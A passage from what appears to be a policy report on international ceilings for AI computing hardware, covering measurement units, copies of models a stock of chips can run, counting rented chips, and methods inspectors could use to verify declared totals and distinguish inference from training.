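| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | One system | Prohibited above the cap |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | One cluster | Needs continuing permission |
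| MIRI agreement | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of older models) | – | One training run | None on the amount |
| MIRI agreement | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or equivalent memory | 16 | One cluster | Allowed at monitored sites |
| MIRI agreement | Annual chip production, no figure | – | The world | Slower growth |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chip production quotas, no figure | – | Producing country or bloc | Slower growth |

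Production limits restrain the world's total much more directly than any one country's. The change in a country's stock over a year is

chips made at home + imports − exports − chips retired

A hypothetical world limit on chip production of ten million H100-equivalents a year would still let one state add five million a year by buying half the output. The limit would also not apply to chips already in use.

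Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a second measure that would fill part of this gap. Export authorities would set quotas on how many chips each buyer may purchase, much as the United States has done unilaterally by capping exports to particular countries. If these quotas covered whole countries, they would limit imports, while production quotas would limit what a country could make and keep. Together, the two measures would restrict the growth of each country's total stock of chips but not fix its level, so a country that started with a large stock would keep its lead.

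The same authors also describe a control that would work on chips already sold. An authority would give each chip a budget of operations, and the owner would need a new licence once the chip had used it up. They intend this to block large training runs, but a counter that recorded every operation would count inference too. If the authority granted each country a fixed number of operations a year, that would be a quota on use, and a country could own any number of chips as long as it left most of them idle. A government that found a way to disable the counters could then use all of its chips.

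Unless an agreement restricts chips in some such way, inference capacity can grow enormously even if all training stops. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, the United States and China declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training runs. *A short summary of AI 2040* says they would probably enforce the pause by verifying that the chips are doing only inference. Chip production continues, and Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports that total computing in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A country that kept a constant share would end up with about ten thousand times its original capacity.

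One commenter on the scenario proposed the reverse, which is to let work on algorithms continue but heavily restrict the supply of computing. The commenter guessed, without giving a calculation, that this alone might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. The policy would limit the total computing available for inference worldwide, but governments would still have to decide how much each country could have.

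## Choosing the unit in which a ceiling is set

Before governments can divide AI hardware among themselves, they must agree on how to measure it. Two stocks of chips that are equal in one unit can differ more than tenfold in how many AI agents they can run. A ceiling could be set in any of six units: the number of chips, their arithmetic speed, the total processing performance (TPP) that American export rules use, the size and speed of their memory, the electrical power they draw, or the tokens they produce.

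The table expresses a stock of one million H100s in all six units. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, with 80 gigabytes of memory that it can read at 3.35 terabytes per second.

| Unit | One million H100s | What it tracks | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 million | Physical objects | Inspectors on site, manufacturers from sales records |
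| Arithmetic speed | 10^21 FLOP/s | Peak rate of calculation | Anyone with a list of the chips and their specifications |
| TPP | 1.6 × 10^10 | Peak rate multiplied by the length of the numbers | The same |
| Memory | 80 million gigabytes, read at 3.35 million terabytes per second | How large a model fits, and how fast the chips can read it | Manufacturers, if they disclose the exact version of each chip |
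| Power | About 1 gigawatt | Size of the facilities | Electricity suppliers |
| Tokens | Up to about 500 million per second | Text produced | The companies that run the models |

The token figure assumes a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, and its derivation comes below.

### Chips and their arithmetic

Chips are easy to define and count, but they differ too much in speed for a count to measure capacity well. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, through the manufacturer Broadcom rose by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled to two million H100-equivalents. A limit on the number of chips would also encourage every state to replace its small chips with the largest ones on the market.

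Unlike a simple chip count, a ceiling in FLOP/s weights each chip by its speed. Inspectors would still count chips, but they would also record the type. The resulting total is a theoretical peak. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026) puts actual use at 35–50% of peak for well-tuned workloads and as low as 10–20% for others.

A treaty that uses FLOP/s also has to specify how many bits each number has. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Nvidia's newer GB200 performs about 10^16 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which is ten times the H100's 16-bit speed but only four times the GB200's own 16-bit speed.

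TPP mostly solves that problem. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number:

- H100 at 16 bits: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- H100 at 8 bits: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The owner of an H100 therefore gains nothing by quoting one format instead of the other. For some chips, the choice of format does matter. The GB300, which followed the GB200, has a TPP of about 60,000 at 4 bits and 40,000 at 16, because Nvidia sped up its 4-bit arithmetic separately. A treaty would have to say which figure counts. The export rules use the highest.

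New chip designs could make both units less reliable measures. Shafiq and Biewer point to chips whose basic operation does more useful work than an ordinary multiplication, and to chips with a particular model's design built permanently into the silicon. A FLOP on such a chip does not represent the same amount of work as a FLOP on an H100.

### Why memory often sets the pace

Memory speed often limits text generation because the chip has to reload the model's weights for every token. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, so the chip does one operation for each byte it reads. An H100 could do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte (989 ÷ 3.35), so it leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle when it generates text for a single user.

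Engineers describe this with the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chip designs, gives as:

achievable speed = min(P, B × I)

P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth (how fast it reads memory), and I is the number of operations per byte. When I is 1, an H100 reaches 3.35 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a third of one percent of its peak. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double that rate, but doubling the peak arithmetic speed would not change it.

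Companies avoid much of this by serving many users at once. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every conversation in the batch, so a hundred conversations raise I to about a hundred. But each conversation also has its own key-value cache, a stored record of the text so far, which the chip must read for that conversation alone. The cache grows with the text. According to the survey, memory bandwidth still limits this part of the work, however large the batch.

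When a model reads a prompt, by contrast, it processes all the tokens in parallel and uses each weight it fetches for thousands of them. *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new memory system, finds that the Chinese model Qwen3 needs roughly a hundred times as many bytes per operation to generate text as to read it.

Arithmetic still matters because a busy service processes some users' prompts while generating text for others. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 GB200s serving Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. Memory limits text generation, which leaves the rack with spare arithmetic capacity to process other users' prompts. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 simultaneous users. FLOP/s is therefore a reasonable guide to capacity for large services with short prompts, but a poor one for services that generate long texts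 for fewer users.

A ceiling in FLOP/s or TPP can misrank chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) explains that the H100 and H200 contain the same logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, but the H200 has more and faster memory. The H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second from memory, 43% more than the H100. A state that replaced every H100 with an H200 could generate up to 43% more text in memory-limited work, but its declared total would not change.

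The gap can be far larger between generations of chips. In *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis replayed real coding sessions, averaging about 27,000 tokens of context, to find how many agents a system could serve at a set speed. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200. The GB300 therefore served 41 times as many agents, although it is only 2.5 times as fast in 16-bit FLOP/s.

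Part of this ratio reflects tuning. Nvidia supplied the software settings for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 itself and warns that there may be room for improvement. A ceiling on memory would also have missed most of the difference, since a GB300 has only about twice the H200's memory and reads it 1.7 times as fast. Much of the rest probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic and from connecting 72 chips so closely that they work almost as one.

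Memory bandwidth is also harder to measure from outside. Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold so far can together read 68–75 million terabytes per second. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales as one figure, so Epoch had to infer the mix from six clues, including the date Nvidia's chief executive hand-delivered the first H200. A treaty could require disclosure, but it would also need a broader definition of memory. Shafiq and Biewer note that a chip from the company Groq would otherwise score zero because it has no external memory of the usual kind, although it moves 150 terabytes per second within the chip.

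### Power and tokens

Electrical power is an attractive unit because suppliers already meter it and no state has to reveal which chips it owns. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts, or a million with about one gigawatt, but the ratio varies in practice. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that this worldwide stock needs over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. According to Epoch AI, a site that Anthropic and Amazon use at New Carlisle has 1.1 gigawatts for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or about 1.6 kilowatts each. At these ratios, a one-gigawatt ceiling would allow between 640,000 and 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

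The spread is even wider in agents per megawatt. Forkast News gives 91,507 for the GB300 and 3,551 for AMD's MI355X at the same speed, though Artificial Analysis itself had again configured the AMD chip. A power ceiling would therefore favour states that can buy the most efficient chips, and at present export controls determine which states those are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also points out that a power meter cannot distinguish an AI model from a weather simulation.

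Tokens are the closest unit to what a government gets from its hardware. But a token count measures use, so converting it into a capacity requires deciding how the hardware would be used. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes two results for the same class of Nvidia rack: 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests, and 804 with five. Both accurately measure the rack's output, though they differ by a factor of 61. In the busier test, one user in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

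Tokens also differ in value. A small model can generate many tokens with little compute, so a quota on tokens would push states towards larger models and more computation per token. Only the company running the models has records of token counts.

### From chips to running copies

Tokens are still useful for working out what a ceiling in some other unit would allow. A copy of a model performs two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for that token, which may be a small part of the total: Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion at a time. Multiplying by the copy's speed gives the FLOP/s that one copy needs, and dividing the hardware's useful speed by that figure gives the number of copies:

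running copies = (chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

Suppose a state has a million H100-equivalents running at 10% of peak speed, and a model with 100 billion active parameters that generates 50 tokens per second.

- Useful speed of the hardware: 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.1 = 10^20 FLOP/s
- Speed needed for one copy: 2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 FLOP/s
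- Running copies: 10^20 ÷ 10^13 = 10^7

That is ten million copies, or ten per chip. By the same formula, negotiators would have to set the ceiling at 100,000 H100-equivalents to limit a state to a million copies of this model.

Ten million is roughly an upper bound, because long contexts lower utilisation. Epoch AI's estimates indicate by how much. They cover the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 (about 8.5 million H100-equivalents) and assume that all of them serve Kimi K2.6. The table gives the utilisation that each estimate implies, counting only the operations for output tokens, and applies it to the example.

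| Length of prompt | Output of all the chips | Implied utilisation | Copies in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens per second | 15% | 15 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 4.5% | 4.5 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 0.4% | 0.4 million |

The first row is above ten million because these chips are newer than the H100 and can use 4-bit weights. The lower rows matter more for policy, since *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents with long contexts now account for most inference traffic. The last row is probably too low for these agents, because Epoch AI treated every request as new, whereas agent software usually keeps the earlier text in the cache and reads only what has been added. One to ten million copies seems a fair reading of the example, and a treaty that gave a more precise figure would be misleading.

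### How a fixed ceiling loosens

Whatever the unit, a fixed ceiling will allow more output every year, partly because hardware improves. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) reports that the 8-bit computing speed of the world's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold over the same period, so each FLOP/s supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as it had a year earlier. A state at its ceiling could get the same kind of gain by replacing old chips with new ones of equal total speed.

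A ceiling on the number of chips would loosen faster. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a Hungarian report on an industry benchmark, says Nvidia's Vera Rubin ran 95% faster than the GB300. A ceiling on power would let arithmetic speed itself grow. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold each year. Its computing power per gigawatt therefore rose by about a third each year.

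Better software can raise the output of chips already installed. The Hungarian report mentions gains of up to 1.6 times on Nvidia hardware since the previous round of the benchmark, and IT-Online reports gains of up to five times on the GB200 within four months, for work that needs quick responses. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) says the company's optimised software reached three times the peak output of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, on the same chips. These are vendors' best cases, and a leading AI company has probably found many of the same improvements already. But a state using ordinary software could still triple its output without acquiring more chips.

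The largest gains come from the models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (February 2026) describes a more moderate estimate by Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain, a factor of 5 to 10 per year. If costs fell tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

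Only part of this fall in price helps a state whose chips are capped. Even if smaller models and better software only tripled efficiency each year, the example's ten million copies would become 270 million copies of equal ability after three years. To keep the number at ten million, the parties would have to cut the ceiling from a million H100-equivalents to 37,000.

The drift is smaller for the most advanced models, because developers often use efficiency gains to build a more capable model, which may need at least as much computing per token as its predecessor. A fixed ceiling could therefore keep limiting use of the best model for years, even as it stopped limiting use of the previous year's models. This may be acceptable if the danger comes from models at the frontier, but less so if a given level of ability stays dangerous once models that need less computing reach it. The ability to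 automate cyberattacks probably does stay dangerous in this way, so a ceiling without scheduled cuts would soon do little to limit such attacks.

### A weighted count

The most workable unit is probably a chip count with an agreed weight for each type of chip. Inspectors would verify the count, and the weights would convert it into a closer measure of capacity. The US–Soviet warhead agreement used a similar rule, assigning a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile so that inspectors didn't have to look inside every missile.

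States would then argue about how much weight to give each chip. If an H100 counts as 1, a GB300 would count as 2.4 by memory bandwidth, 2.5 by 16-bit speed and 3.8 by its highest TPP. On the agent benchmark, it would count as 41 if an H200 counts as 1. A country with 100,000 GB300s could therefore declare a total anywhere from 240,000 to about four million, depending on the measure.

Specifications are public and stable, so they are easier to agree on, but the agent benchmark suggests that they can misstate real capacity by a factor of ten or more. American export rules combine two of them, setting limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth per chip. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) rates chips for inference by their memory and the connections between chips as well as their arithmetic. Such an index should track real capacity better, but its results depend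 on the models and software used to calculate it, and each side would have an interest in choosing ones that made its own chips look slow.

A treaty could start with specifications and let a technical committee adjust the weights at fixed intervals. If a revision raised a chip's weight, a state that had been complying could immediately exceed the ceiling. Applying new weights only to chips installed afterwards would prevent that but leave older chips undercounted.

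### Which chips count

Idle chips should count toward the ceiling, because the purpose of limiting capacity is to limit what a state could do at short notice, and an idle chip takes little time to switch on. There can be many such chips. In its work on memory, Epoch AI cites a press report of about 700,000 unsold H200s at the start of 2026, and notes that some chips never go into service. Chips in a warehouse should count against the state where the warehouse is located. A state could subtract chips that inspectors had watched being destroyed, and perhaps chips under seal, although a state leaving the agreement could break the seals.

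Consumer devices are a harder case. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says that before ChatGPT, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. If each had a fiftieth of the speed of an H100, one year's production would equal two million H100-equivalents, twice the stock in the example. But these chips have little memory and slow connections, and they are scattered among private homes, so no government could count them or easily make them work together.

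Exempting consumer chips is reasonable as long as they stay scattered. Koopmanschap and Barten restrict their analysis to specialised AI chips. They leave open whether consumer hardware could be used to break an agreement, but warn that this will get easier as hardware improves. A treaty could count consumer chips once somebody assembles enough of them in one place. The MIRI agreement's threshold, the equivalent of 16 H100s per cluster, would work for this if it covered every type of chip.

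### Foreign-owned and rented capacity

An American company may own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Japanese customer. A treaty could count the data centre's capacity against the ceiling of the country where it stands, its owner's country or its user's country. Epoch AI publishes estimates of who owns AI chips and, separately, of who uses them (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), because the two differ so much.

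Location is the best basis for counting chips towards a country's ceiling. The host state can admit inspectors and cut the power, and if the agreement collapsed it could seize the chips, whoever owned them. Outsiders can also use customs records as a rough check. Epoch AI uses them to estimate that 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The main objection is that a host would use up its allowance serving foreign customers. If half of an American data centre's customers were European, all of its chips would still count towards the American ceiling.

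Ownership is less reliable because companies can hold chips through subsidiaries and joint ventures. Of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, Epoch AI had traced only 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Companies can also transfer ownership by signing a contract, without moving the chips.

Counting chips by location alone doesn't account for rental, though. Suppose two states are each at their ceiling of a million H100-equivalents, and one rents half of the other's chips. The renter can now run 1.5 million without either state breaking the rule. This doesn't matter if the treaty is meant to limit the world's total, since every chip is still counted once, but it defeats a treaty meant to keep rivals roughly equal. In that case, large leases between members should move part of the allowance from the host to the renter for as long as they last.

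The gap is worse when the host has not joined the agreement, because its chips count against no member's ceiling. The simplest remedy is to count capacity in non-member states against any member whose government or companies own or rent it. If the owner and the renter come from different members, the capacity should count against the renter's state, because the renter uses the chips. The MIRI agreement addresses the opposite case by restricting non-members' access to computing in member states.

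Cloud companies already have much of the information needed to apply these rules. Their billing records show the types of chip and the hours each customer has used, and the revoked American order of 2023 required them to verify the identity of foreign customers. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that such records cover one provider at a time, and a customer can split its work among several. A government that rented 10,000 chips from each of fifty companies would have half a million, but each provider would see only a mid-sized customer. Adding up these rentals would require providers to report large customers, and the parent company or government behind each one, to a common register.

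## Checking a declared total and the use made of it

To check a ceiling, inspectors would have to confirm that the chips a state declares are where it says they are, and look for chips it has not declared. If the ceiling covers only inference hardware, rather than all AI chips, they would also have to confirm that nobody uses that hardware for training.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification in a similar way for AI rules of many kinds. They note that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice. The weakest part is the search for undeclared hardware if the ceiling covers all chips, and probably the task of distinguishing inference from training if it covers inference alone.

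### Counting declared chips

The simplest method needs no new technology. A government submits a register of its data centres and the serial numbers of the chips in each. Inspectors count the chips and check a random sample of the numbers, then install cameras and watch the entrances to record every chip that enters or leaves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that a register and on-site counts could be working within a year, and monitored entrances within two. The precedent is START, the 1991 arms treaty under which American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile plants. The main obstacle is political, since governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings.

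Under a ceiling, undeclared chips are a bigger worry than missing ones, because a chip that disappears from a declared site still counts toward the state's total. A state gains more by hiding chips in an unlisted room, or by reporting old chips as scrapped and moving them elsewhere. Inspectors could prevent false scrapping reports by watching the chips being destroyed. To guard against hidden rooms, Baker and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which compares nuclear facilities with their plans during construction.

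Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it could be. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is two to four years away. The method depends on a secret key inside each chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips would resist tampering by a capable state that has them in its own building. Fixing this could mean replacing the hardware, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing just four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

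New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and again at testing, packaging and installation, and investigate any that failed to arrive. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough to control new chips, partly because governments could halt production at the few plants involved if tracking failed. They also think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's tracking, which a treaty would depend on most.

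If tracking works, any hidden stock has to come from chips made before the treaty. It can't grow, and it matters less as its chips age, so the search for undeclared chips would be hardest in the first few years.

### Finding undeclared chips

Public information already shows who owns most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million chips, 78% of the world total, to their owners. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They take that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

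Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI compiled a catalogue of large data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images, but it covers only 15% of the chips. The catalogue includes only sites large enough to confirm from public sources, so a government with inspectors and spies should be able to locate a much larger share.

Data centres are identifiable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 megawatts of heat, and removing it usually takes tall cooling towers or large water chillers. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled units as a hotel or hospital, and one with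 100 fits in a twelve-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten set the threshold at about 10 megawatts, largely because of one researcher's open-source image classifier. It found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. They acknowledge that this single analysis shows that sites of 10 megawatts can be found but doesn't establish the smallest site anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

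The test also involved data centres that nobody was trying to hide. A state could put one underground or inside a factory that already has large cooling towers, and generate the electricity on site so that no utility would notice the demand. Koopmanschap and Barten write that, with such measures, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic. They think searching for secret data centres might work above 50,000 chips, but that a treaty should rely on tracking the chips instead.

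The people who work on a hidden site may be easier to find than the site itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) recommends paying whistleblowers and suggests offering them and their families asylum. The American financial regulator already pays whistleblowers, and has given them more than $2 billion since 2010. Another precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows short-notice inspections of any site in a member state, with no right of refusal, though no member has ever requested one. Baker and colleagues note that the published credits for large AI models list many contributors, from 287 for GPT-4 to 1,254 for Google's Gemini. That helps inspectors less with inference, because a hidden site that only runs a finished model needs builders, suppliers and technicians but hardly any researchers. A government could also choose these workers for their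 loyalty.

### How much a hidden site would matter

An undeclared site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be a serious violation of a ban on large training runs. At 40% of peak speed, it could perform 10^24 FLOP, the superintelligence draft's limit, in about three days. The same site would add capacity equal to 1% of a national ceiling of a million H100-equivalents. That is far less than the uncertainty in the declared total, since the weight given to a single chip type can vary by more than half depending on the unit chosen. Hidden capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents would add 10%, which is more worrying but would rarely change which of two rivals was ahead.

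A high ceiling is therefore much easier to verify than a training ban, but the advantage shrinks as the ceiling falls. If negotiators cut the total to 50,000 H100-equivalents to hold back automated research, a hidden site of 10,000 would add a fifth to what the state could use, and one of 100,000 would triple it. Even under a high ceiling, a small share of the national total can be a large capability, since 10,000 H100-equivalents could run up to 100,000 copies of the model in the earlier example.

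The comparison also assumes that the hidden chips are in one place, which inference doesn't require. A state could spread 100,000 H100-equivalents across a hundred ordinary commercial buildings, and no site would be large enough for satellites to pick out. Spreading them out would require more staff and more deliveries, which would raise the risk of a leak. But satellite images would be nearly useless, and inspectors would have to notice that the chips had gone missing on the way from the factory. A treaty limiting inference thus depends even more on chip tracking than one limiting training does.

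### Limiting communication between groups of chips

If a ceiling covers only inference hardware, inspectors have to make sure the hardware is used only for inference. One approach is to make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between groups of chips. In the usual form of large-scale training, each group works on different text, and the groups continually combine their corrections to the model's weights. A group that serves customers only has to receive prompts and send back answers, which means transferring very little data.

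Scher and Thiergart work out the difference for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights, on groups of 128 H100s:

- Training: two bytes per weight makes about 810 gigabytes, which each group has to send every 6.2 seconds. That is 131 gigabytes per second.
- Inference: a group that reads 40,000 tokens a second, at 17 bits per token, needs 85 kilobytes per second.

Training takes about 1.5 million times as much communication as inference. Developers can narrow the gap by combining corrections less often and compressing them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each method could cut communication by a factor of about 100, and that both together would bring training down to 13 megabytes per second. They propose a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough for the inference in their example but about a hundred times too slow for training, even with both methods.

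The limit would need exceptions. At that speed, loading the model onto a group of chips would take 75 days, so operators would occasionally need a fast connection, under supervision. Images and video would exceed the limit, and text from newer machines might too. At 17 bits per token, the Nvidia rack that produced 48,929 tokens a second would need 104 kilobytes per second just to send its output. Compression would help, but negotiators would probably have to revise the limit with every generation of chips.

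The limit also doesn't stop a group from training by itself. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in seven and a half months. The method would work well against runs of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, but it couldn't enforce the superintelligence draft's much lower FLOP limit without smaller groups or additional checks.

Its main advantage is that inspectors can verify it by using cameras and inspecting the cables, without seeing anyone's code. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as high and estimate in one place that it would take less than a year, and in another less than two years.

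### Recognising training from outside

Training and inference use electricity differently, so inspectors might be able to tell them apart without seeing the model or the data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 162 kinds of work on nine types of chip. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Using these readings, their classifier picked out training with 98.2% accuracy.

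They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The disguises included mixing training with inference, slowing the chip down and imitating cryptocurrency mining. When tested on families of disguise it had never seen, the classifier still caught at least 90% in fifteen of twenty. Its accuracy on the hardest families, which a state would choose, was between 43% and 87%. The state would also control the software that reports the readings, so the results hold only if the chips have hardware that prevents the state from faking them.

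An external sensor avoids the problem of faked readings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped one around a power cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson taught the detector what the permitted work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and had it flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows containing training, including training in five kinds of disguise. When training alternated with inference, it caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

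This is the most encouraging result so far, but it comes from one chip running a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, inspectors monitoring a million chips would get more than 100,000 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to establish a rate.

The method's other weakness is that permitted work has to be recorded on the state's own chips. Kimpson tested what happens if the operator secretly trains during the recording that sets the alarm threshold. A minute and a half of training in about half an hour of recording was enough to hide a later training run that shared the chip with inference. The detector showed no sign of a fault, and it passed an obvious test by still detecting open training more than 99% of the time.

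Inspectors could guard against this by reading the code during the recording, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. A government might accept that once, but it would have to allow it again whenever its models or software changed much, and AI companies change both constantly.

All of these methods are designed to detect the step in which a model's weights change. They would miss a state generating text on inference hardware and training on it elsewhere, which is the practice that makes the boundary so difficult. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that communication limits would not prevent it. Text for a training run looks the same in network traffic as text for a customer. If generation takes 80–90% of the chip time in reinforcement learning, a state that moved it all to inference hardware could get five to ten times as much reinforcement learning out of its permitted training chips. A ceiling on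 inference alone would have to include a generous allowance for this, or negotiators would have to accept that their separate limit on training hardware was much looser than it looked.

### Re-running declared work

A more direct check is to repeat some of the work. The operator keeps a record of what its chips did, including the code, the data and saved copies of the weights. Inspectors pick segments at random and run them again on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the record is probably genuine. For inference, inspectors would feed recorded prompts to the declared model and see whether it gave the recorded answers.

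Inspectors can reduce the work of checking by re-running only a sample of the recorded segments. If a fraction f of the segments is false and inspectors re-run n of them, the chance of missing every false one is (1 − f)^n. If 1% are false, 300 checks leave a 5% chance of missing them all, whether the country has ten thousand chips or ten million. The calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes a false record. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might design code or data to produce matching results for work it never did, and they list tests for such fakes among the unsolved problems.

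A genuine record can also be incomplete, because the chips may have done other work as well. To rule that out, inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with what the hardware could have done. Scher and Thiergart point out that an operator could get around this check by claiming to have repeated calculations and using the time for something else. Chips often do repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that officially takes 10^25 FLOP may really take 1.5 × 10^25. Power sensors might reveal a false claim, but Baker and colleagues expect their margin of error to be significant.

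Recording what passes between the machines is another way to catch omissions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would capture a cluster's network traffic for later checking, but the device is so far only a schematic design.

Re-running would also put an AI company's most sensitive material at risk. The company would have to keep customers' prompts on file and load its weights onto a computer that a rival government had helped to secure. In principle, the trusted computer would report only whether the record was correct, but both governments would have to believe that it leaked nothing else.

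### What is ready

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates from late 2024 next to the assessment by Baker and colleagues, who give no dates.

| Method | What it checks | Scher and Thiergart: time needed | Baker and colleagues: main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and on-site counts | Declared chips | Under 1 year | Tracing chips that already exist |
| Location signals | Declared chips | 2–4 years | Weak security in today's chips |
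| Slow links between groups | No large training run | Under 1 or under 2 years | – |
| Comparison with recorded power use | Nothing but declared work | Under 2 years | Imprecise; sensors and analysis unproven |
| Partial re-running | Declared work is genuine | 1–5 years | Trusted computers, faked records |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Almost any rule | 2–5 years | Needs redesigned hardware |
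| Whistleblowers | Any violation | – | Nearly ready, but effectiveness unclear |

Two years later, progress on the technical methods looks slower than these estimates. Kimpson found no earlier experiment that compared a chip's power use with a recording of permitted work, and his own covers a single chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. For instance, a built-in meter that counts a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

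Tools for monitoring inference in ordinary commerce are more advanced, but they wouldn't transfer to a treaty. Ansari found that fifteen of his twenty mechanisms could build on technology that major providers already use. They work when the company running the model cooperates and the suspect is a customer. None works against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, because the state can tamper with the monitoring or lie about which model it is running. Ansari's ratings of the mechanisms are largely his own judgement, but a log seems unlikely to restrain a government that controls it.

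All this favours a ceiling on all AI chips rather than on inference hardware alone. Inspectors could begin counting chips within a year or so, but nobody has shown that they could reliably police inference by a state determined to cheat. If their instruments failed, they would still know how much hardware there was and could have it switched off. The drawback is that the treaty would also limit training hardware.

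### Conversion time

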